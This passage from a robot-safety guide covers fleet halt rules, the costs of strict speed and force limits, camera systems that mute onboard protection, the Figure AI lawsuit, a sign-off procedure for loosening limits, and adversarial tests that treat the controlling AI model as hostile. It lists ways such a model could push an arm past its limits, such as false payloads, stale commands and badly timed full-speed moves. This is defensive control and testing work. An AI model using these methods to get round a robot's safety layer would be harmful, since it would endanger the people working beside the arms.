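The stops are not always independent, since a voltage dip can stop every arm in one warehouse. The rule should therefore halt one site if all the stops occur there, and the whole fleet if they occur at several sites. The rule will miss hazards that trigger no safety stops, such as a wrongly shelved bottle or a slowly filling aisle, so staff reports should also count toward the alarm.

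The stop counter should run on a different cloud from the model. Otherwise, an intruder on the model's servers could hide the stops, and an ordinary outage could disable both the model and the alarm. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. As a backup, each site controller can count stops through a direct connection to its own robots.

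The halt signal must also get through. If robots keep working until they receive a stop message, a network failure can block the message. If they need constant permission to continue, a failure of the permission server stops the whole fleet. A reasonable compromise is for the site controller to give permission for an hour at a time, so a short outage doesn't stop work and the site can still cut off the model on its own.

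A badly designed halt would cause the same kind of mass stop that blocked the roads in Wuhan. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The example arms could likewise carry out their stored exit motion before stopping. Each site could restart when its staff were ready, using the previous model or a conventional program.

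## Deciding whether limits may be loosened

Every protection described so far makes a robot slower, weaker or more likely to stop. The company paying for the robots will notice this, and eventually someone will ask to raise a limit.

### What strict limits cost

Suppose the example arm carries each box 2 m and spends another 4 s gripping and releasing it. The table shows how many boxes it could move in an hour at the speeds worked out earlier, ignoring acceleration time.

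| Speed | When the arm must keep to it | Boxes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | Nobody is within 1.4 m | 600 |
| 0.49 m/s | It may hit a chest | 445 |
| 0.25 m/s | Someone is 0.66 m away | 300 |
| 0.13 m/s | It may hit a face or trap a hand | 186 |

Halving the speed reduces output by only a quarter here, because gripping takes the same time at any speed. Stops can reduce output more. A person who walks straight across the arm's 2.1 m protective field is inside it for 2.6 s. One crossing a minute therefore stops the arm for about 4% of the time if it restarts by itself, but for more than half the time if someone needs another 30 s to reset it. Stops also make output hard to predict, which is a problem if another machine is waiting for the arm. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source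 of randomness in cycle times.

The measured losses are large too. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* cites a controller that continuously rescaled its safety zones and cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones under ISO/TS 15066, and a survey in which 75% of German integrators said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Integrators sell installations, so their complaint is unsurprising. But 43.8% of the problems they reported came from the risk assessment, which they found slow and largely subjective. This fits the earlier finding that two competent assessors could approve speeds that differ by a factor of three or four.

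A slow robot may still be worth having. Zanella and colleagues cite studies in which people working with robots cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people working alone.

Strict force limits can also leave a robot too weak for the job. In The Star's *Nvidia seeks to make humanoid AI robots safer around humans* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, argues that makers can't avoid the safety problem by building a robot so weak that it only brushes against people, because it would be "not going to be able to do useful work". Holding up a 25 kg box, for example, takes about 245 N, well above the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. A Class I robot, limited to 50 N, could barely hold the example arm's 5 kg payload.

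His argument applies to robots built with weak motors. A strong robot can subtract the weight of its load and limit only the remaining force, if its controller has the correct mass for the load. The operator then can't count on the motors being too weak to hurt anyone and has to rely on the safety layer instead.

### More speed without more harm

Some of the lost time comes from poor information, and an integrator can recover it without letting the robot hit anyone harder.

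Arms with a touch-sensitive skin often use one contact threshold for the whole robot. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) argue in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* that this causes needless stops, because the force of a collision depends on which link hits and on its effective mass at that moment. Their system estimates the force separately for each link while the arm moves, and interrupts the motion only if the estimate is too high. In a mock pick-and-place job with a UR10e, it raised productivity by more than 45% without raising the permitted force on a person.

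Distance limits also leave room for improvement. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) points out that ISO 10218-2 gives only minimum distances, which integrators have to increase to suit their sensors and risk analysis. The increase is smaller with a better sensor. For the example arm, cutting the reaction time from 0.3 s to 0.1 s doubles the permitted speed at 1.2 m, from 0.41 to 0.82 m/s. Parma and colleagues attribute other needless stops to the usual assumption that a person keeps walking at a constant speed.

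Raising a force threshold lets the robot hit people harder. Some published thresholds rest on weak evidence, as the section on contact explained, so the true limits may be lower. An integrator who distrusts a threshold should measure the contact before raising or lowering it.

### Cameras that can switch protection off

NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics in June 2026. It combines the IGX Thor robot computer, the Halos Core operating system, and software that uses cameras around a building to change how robots behave.

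NVIDIA gives the example of an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors wrongly register cargo and walls as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. AI software tracks people and the forklift through the building's cameras, combining the views and discarding information that arrives late. While the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, a decision program on an isolated part of the chip mutes the forklift's onboard safety system so that the forklift can work at full speed. The program turns the system back on when a worker steps into the area. Another component checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar lighting, any of which also turns the safety system back on.

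Factories have long muted light curtains while a pallet passes through. The risk of letting an external system change a robot's limits depends on whether it can only tighten them or can also loosen them. If cameras can only slow the robot down, a person they miss is no worse off than before, because the onboard protection still works, but if they can mute that protection, the person may have none. Suppose the cameras miss one entry in 1,000, and people enter the loading area 50 times a day while the forklift's protection is muted. About once every 20 days, someone would be near the forklift without being detected by either system. The camera check would not help if the picture was normal and the software simply failed to recognize a crouching worker.

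The cameras' delay also adds to the distance needed. If they take 0.5 s to respond, and a forklift moving at 2 m/s needs another 1 s to stop, the worker walks 2.4 m in those 1.5 s and the forklift travels 2 m. The monitored area would have to start at least 4.4 m from the forklift, before any allowance for reach or measurement error.

The forklift gains speed because it stops using its own protection, so the camera system needs to be at least as reliable as the protection it replaces. The documents published so far do not establish that, so NVIDIA's conclusion that "safety and productivity are no longer in tension" is too strong.

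| Part of Halos | Status |
|---|---|
| Halos Core | Assessed against car safety standards; early access for robots |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor link | TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, was inspecting their readiness for certification in June 2026 |
| Trailer-loading forklift | TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept |
| Software for external cameras | Early access, open source |
| Agility's Digit with Halos parts | Inspection in NVIDIA's lab planned, then third-party certification |

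NVIDIA's technical post calls Halos Core "certified to automotive safety standards". The press release, NVIDIA (2026), instead refers to an inspection by TÜV SÜD, another testing company, for the car standard ISO 26262. Neither description covers a robot, so an assessor should ask for the certificate and check its scope. Inspecting a safety concept means reviewing the plan for making a system safe, which doesn't measure how often the finished system fails. NVIDIA's product page still describes Halos Core for its robot computer as early-access software.

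NVIDIA also runs the lab that inspects how customers have built its parts into their robots. The lab is therefore not independent of the company that sells the parts, although the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the lab and an outside body must still issue the final certificate.

Companies are moving faster than this work. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to work without fences within 18 months, although the standards for them are far from ready. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Generative Bionics, an Italian maker of humanoids with touch-sensitive skin, plans a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, and ISO 25785-1 may be published by then.

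### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Silicon Valley maker of humanoid robots, alleges in a lawsuit that commercial pressure affected safety work at the company. He filed the suit in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

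Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes Gruendel's complaint against Figure. He alleges that when he joined, the company had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots, and that two executives told him they disliked written product requirements. He says that in July 2025 he tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit, and that the force was twenty times the threshold of pain and, by his own calculation, more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. The claim is hard to check because Gizmodo gives neither the force in newtons nor the part of the body. Twenty times the ISO/TS 15066 clamping limit would be 1,300 N for a face and 2,800 N for a chest.

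Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Gizmodo and Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* both quote the complaint as describing a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep. Robotics & Automation News (2025) gives three-quarters of an inch but credits Futurism, which published Landymore's article, so the larger figure is almost certainly a copying error.

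The allegations about removed protections bear most directly on limits. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists Gruendel's claims that Figure dropped a certification for its emergency stop and scaled back a safety plan after the investors who had seen it put their money in. Landymore reports the allegation that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it. According to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, Gruendel alleges that the safety staff never approved the removal and that weekly safety meetings with the chief executive gradually became quarterly.

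Figure denies the allegations, and a spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that his claims are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel's side points to a $10,000 raise and a favorable review about a month before he lost his job. Figure's lawyers could point to a June 2025 LinkedIn post in which he praised the company's "safety-forward approach" when discussing its battery. Figure had not filed a response when Mike Kalil wrote about the case, and no ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026.

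### One update, 10,000 arms

A company's limits can loosen even if it does nothing like what Figure allegedly did. Suppose a supplier's update raises the example arm's speed limit from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s. Output in the box-moving job would rise by about 6%, to 635 boxes an hour. Across the fleet, that equals the work of 590 extra arms, so the company would be tempted to accept the update.

The arm could then hit someone with 44% more energy, and the separation distance would grow from 1.4 m to 1.64 m. Any site that kept its old scanner zones would now let people get too close, even though nobody there had decided to accept that. One integrator who misjudges a limit endangers the people around one installation. A supplier who misjudges it endangers people at every site on the same day. (Keeping safety settings out of remote updates, as recommended earlier, prevents this.)

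A trial would probably not reveal that a looser limit causes more injuries. Suppose the old limit leads to one injury per 1,000 arms a year and the new one to two. A site that tried the new limit on 100 arms for a year would have an 82% chance of seeing no injuries, but a fleet of 10,000 arms would have about 20 injuries a year instead of 10. Evidence for a looser limit therefore has to come from measured distances, stopping times and forces.

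An update can also loosen protection without changing any safety setting. If a system uses external cameras to determine when to mute a robot's protection, a new version of the detection software that misses more people has the same effect as a wider limit. The procedure for changing limits should cover such software too.

### A procedure for changing a limit

The following steps put into practice Universal Robots' rule that a changed safety setting calls for an updated approval.

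1. The site that wants the change asks for it in writing, giving the old and new values, the arms affected and the expected gain. The model's supplier may suggest a change, but neither the supplier nor the model can submit or approve one.
2. An engineer looks for another way to get the same gain. Raising the limit to 1.2 m/s saves 0.33 s per box. Moving the shelf 40 cm closer saves 0.4 s at the old speed.
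3. The engineer recalculates every setting that depended on the old value, including scanner zones, and takes measurements on the real arm. These include the longest stopping time with the heaviest load, and the contact force if people may touch the arm. If the change relies on a detector, the evidence must include how often that detector misses people.
4. Two people sign. One is responsible for the site's risk assessment, and the other is a safety engineer whose pay does not depend on output. If either refuses, the limit stays as it is. Each site signs for its own arms, even if the supplier has already approved the value.
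5. Technicians apply the change at one site first, separately from any model update, so that nobody has to guess which change caused a problem. The approval expires after a fixed period, such as 90 days, and a technician then restores the old value unless both people sign again.
6. The old limits stay on the arm. On a Universal Robots arm, the integrator can store them as the reduced mode, so that staff can restore them with a switch. This works only if the site is not already using reduced mode for something else.

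Loosening a limit should require two signatures, but anyone on site should be able to tighten a limit without approval. If a worker has to ask permission to slow a robot arm down, the arm will keep running fast while the worker waits for an answer.

People can gradually stop following the procedure even when the paperwork is in order. The table lists some signs of this. Several resemble the allegations against Figure, and an operator should look for them however the court rules.

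| Sign | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Someone has bypassed or unplugged a stop | Press every emergency stop on a schedule and compare the wiring with the drawings |
| Protective stops become much rarer, though the layout and work have not changed | Compare the arms' event logs from month to month |
| Temporary values outlast their expiry date | Compare the arms' settings with the signed record |
| Managers overrule the safety staff, or don't ask them | Look for changes that lack a safety engineer's signature |
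| Staff report near misses in private but not through the reporting system | Ask the safety staff what people have told them |
| Safety meetings become shorter or less frequent | Check the calendar |

A fall in protective stops can have a good cause or a bad one. If a group of arms that usually logs 20 stops a shift logs only two, people may have learned to keep clear, or someone may have shrunk a scanner's field to get more work done. A technician can check the field by walking toward an arm along a tape measure on the floor and noting the distance at which the arm stops.

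Anyone who finds one of these signs should return the affected arms to their old limits before looking for the cause. In the example, lowering the limit from 1.2 to 1.0 m/s for a day would reduce the number of boxes a site handles that day by less than 6%.

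## Testing the layer as if the model were hostile

An integrator who relies on a limit has to show that the arm obeys it. If the safety layer does not depend on the model, an assessor can replace the model with a program that sends the worst commands it can and check whether the arm ever exceeds a limit.

The test program has to connect where the model connects and have every permission the model has. If the model can move the speed slider, switch digital outputs or declare a payload, the program should try all of these. It should also replace any learned component on the robot.

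Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*. An operator deliberately steered a real arm at obstacles, and a command filter kept it from hitting them. A program can test the layer more thoroughly, because it can run all night and try motions that wouldn't occur to a person.

The arm passes if it never exceeds the worst case the integrator planned for, which for the example arm is a speed of 1.2 m/s and a distance of 24 cm past a safety plane. An instrument separate from the robot should measure both. The ordinary controller slows most excessive commands, so the safety controller may never have to act during the test. To test the safety controller on its own, the assessor needs a test mode from the manufacturer that turns off this slowing. Without one, the assessor can test the two controllers only together.

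### Commands to try

Tests should first drive the arm at full speed toward every safety plane, joint limit and zone edge, from many starting points. The timing should vary too, because a filter that checks commands ten times a second lets an arm at 1.0 m/s travel 10 cm between checks. Hobbs and colleagues simulated four filters at that rate while the main controller commanded full acceleration toward a boundary, and noted that one of them could use an extra buffer to ensure safety.

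Commands that rapidly flip between full speed left and full speed right can heat the motors, make a filter switch on and off, and shake the box out of the gripper, which the safety controller does not monitor. The tester should measure a stop immediately afterwards, in case the reversals have made it longer.

To test how the layer handles stale and missing commands, the tester unplugs the network cable while the arm is moving, replays an old action chunk, and delivers other chunks late or out of order. An arm that has just received a chunk may still have 1.25 m of motion stored. The arm passes if its timer stops it within the integrator's time limit and it reaches one of the exit states that Gill-Lakhowal wants factories to approve in advance.

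A false payload can distort force limits as well as the momentum limit. If the program declares a 5 kg payload, which weighs 49 N, while the gripper is empty, a controller that subtracts the load's weight could let the arm press upward with 189 N while registering only 140 N.

A valid command can still cause harm at the wrong moment. The program should command full speed just as someone reaches the edge of a zone, during the 500 ms that reduced mode can take to apply, and as soon as a protective stop ends. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary tasks in an unlucky order could defeat all seven humanoid command filters tested, and that a targeted search exposed 1.86 times as many failures as a random one. The tester should therefore spend part of the time varying the commands that came closest to a violation.

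The tester should repeat these commands in worse conditions. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) simulated a humanoid among 5, 15 and 30 obstacles. With 5 obstacles, four of the five filters had no collisions, so an integrator who tested only that scene could not have told those four apart. With 15, a barrier filter did best. With 30, every filter had collisions, and a different type narrowly beat the barrier filter. Noise and delay in the obstacle data also changed the results. The study covered only one task.

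*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a failure in shared scheduling, memory, power or state estimation can disable both the policy and its safeguards. If the filter shares a computer with the policy, the tester should overload that computer, fill its memory and interrupt its power while the hostile commands continue.

### Physical measurements

Annex H of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers how to measure stopping time and distance. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* describes how the company measures category 1 stops for its arms' base and shoulder joints at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, reach and load. Testing every combination takes 27 measurements per joint, or 270 stops per joint with ten repeats of each.

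Doosan also warns that the stopping distance can be longer when the movements of several joints overlap. A remote model may move all the joints at once, so the assessor should test such motions with the heaviest load and the arm moving downward. The assessor then enters the longest time and distance into the separation formula, where an extra 0.1 s of braking adds 21 cm to the required separation. COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol from an EU-funded project on robots in shared spaces, requires a device that records braking distance and stopping time.

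COVR's *Test Robot Arm Does Not Overreach Vertical Planes* (2020) tests safety planes by placing a movable frame where the virtual plane should be and checking that no part of the arm or its tool passes it. The assessor should run this test with the largest object the gripper can hold.

Contact tests need an instrument that yields like a human body part and records force and pressure. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* covers contact that traps a body part. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) covers trapping, free impacts, calibration and the test report. RIA (2018), a technical report on such tests, warns that even a robot sold with force limiting is not safe "out of the box".

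DGUV compared force-measuring devices from several makers and found typical deviations of 5% to 10% in the maximum force. A reading of 130 N on one device could therefore be 143 N on another, which is over the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. Keeping readings below about 127 N allows for a 10% deviation.

To measure detection delay, the tester can move a dummy leg into the zone on a motorized rail at 1.6 m/s and film the leg and the arm together. At 1,000 frames a second, a 0.1 s reaction spans 100 frames. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* also uses a high-speed camera. The program should accelerate the arm toward the leg as the leg enters the zone, and in some runs the gripper should hold a box that blocks the sensor's view.

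Class I robots have their own force test, in which the manufacturer measures the greatest clamping force downward and sideways. This force may not exceed 50 N (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). The robot meets this limit without safety functions, so one that passes stays within 50 N even if an intruder deletes every setting, which is the strongest independence from the model that any test here can show.

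Contact at 50 N may still hurt. Ferraro and colleagues say that 50 N was below the onset of pain everywhere on the body in the Mainz study, but in the trial with 40 men described earlier, pain began at an average of 24 N in the most sensitive place. They also found that the final draft of the standard gave the minimum contact area as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another. At 50 N, the smaller area doubles the pressure.

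### What testing can prove

If every trial has the same chance *p* of a violation, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no violations, the violation rate is below about 0.1% per trial, with 95% confidence. At 20 seconds each, the trials take about 17 hours.

The result applies only to commands like those in the test, and a hostile model can send others. Even if the test covers the right kind of command, it can miss rare failures. If one command sequence in 10,000 breaks a limit, 3,000 random trials have a 74% chance of missing every such sequence. A hostile model that controlled the whole fleet could try 43 million sequences in a day.

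Proving a failure rate by testing alone takes far longer. The stricter end of PL d is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, and showing that a layer meets it would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or some 3,400 robot-years. Hobbs and colleagues give commercial aviation's target for the worst failures as one in a billion flight hours, which would take about 340,000 years of failure-free testing to show.

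The fleet of 10,000 arms could accumulate 30 million hours in 125 days. But a failed limit has no symptoms, so technicians would have to test every arm at the end. By then, people would have worked beside the arms for four months.

Certification therefore rests mainly on design analysis. Engineers estimate how often each part fails dangerously, then give credit for redundancy and for faults the system detects itself. Under the new ISO 10218, a PL d function with fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours may use a single channel with automatic tests. According to ELE Times, meeting that limit requires a channel that runs for 62 years on average before a dangerous failure, and tests that detect 90% of such failures. With two channels, 43 years and 60% are enough.

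Tests can check the claims behind this calculation. If the design has two position sensors on each joint, the tester disconnects one and checks that the arm stops. A few trials per fault are enough, because they only need to show whether the mechanism works at all. Testers can also use worst-case commands and a tape measure to find errors that design analysis won't, such as a safety plane in the wrong place or a digital output wired to a safety input.

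### When to repeat the tests

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the validation of protective devices, safety settings and contact limits. Changes to the installation can make any of the validation results out of date. Ferraro and colleagues report that a manufacturer's instructions must list the tests needed after someone changes a part or adds optional equipment, including software, that can affect the safety functions.

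| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tool or heavier load | Stopping, safety planes, contact force and pressure, false payload |
| Moved cell or shelving | Zones, safety planes, detection delay, places where the arm could trap someone |
| New firmware | All command types, stopping and fault tests, on one arm of each hardware version |
| Changed limit | That limit, and every distance or force that depends on it |

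Kirschner and colleagues note that even a minor change to a cell requires new force measurements, which take up to a working day. An operator with 10,000 arms can save time by sharing the firmware results among identical arms. Results that depend on the surroundings apply only to the site where the tester measured them.

### Does a new remote model need a retest?

In principle, the layer does not need to be retested when the model is replaced, because the hostile test program has already sent it worse commands than the new model is likely to send. Hobbs and colleagues list avoiding retesting as a benefit of runtime assurance.

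The assessor can check the independence claim by asking the integrator which test results might change with a new model. Any answer other than "none" means there is a dependence on the model. For example, the integrator may have measured contact forces only along the old model's paths, or the old model may never have picked up anything longer than the tool in the safety settings. A filter may also take people's positions from the model. The integrator should remove the dependence, for example with a stricter limit or a separate sensor. Otherwise, the integrator must retest after every update, which would take 52 days a year at each installation if updates are weekly and each retest takes a day.

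Repeating a few measurements after the first model update is still worthwhile. The results should match the old ones within measurement error, and any larger difference needs an explanation. A new model also needs its own tests for harms the safety layer cannot catch, such as handing over the wrong medicine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

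### Checklist for an assessor

| Check | The installation passes if |
|---|---|
| Access | The hostile program has the model's connection and all its permissions, and replaces any learned component on the robot |
| Speed and position | No outside measurement exceeds the worst case in the risk assessment |
| Safety controller | It stops the arm when the ordinary controller does not slow it |
| Reversals | The arm keeps hold of its load and stops within the usual time |
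| Lost or stale commands | The arm reaches an approved exit state in time |
| False payload | Speed and force stay within limits for every value the interface accepts |
| Worst moment | The arm stays within limits during zone entries, mode changes and restarts |
| Shared resources | The protection still works when the computer is overloaded or loses power |
| Stopping | The longest measured stop is no longer than the one in the separation formula |
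| Contact | Force and pressure stay below their limits by more than the instrument's error |
| Detection | The slowest detection is within the assumed reaction time, even with a partly blocked view |
| Faults | The arm stops after each single fault on the test list |
| Settings | Every arm matches the signed record |
| Retests | The safety file names the tests for each kind of change, and a new model requires none of them |
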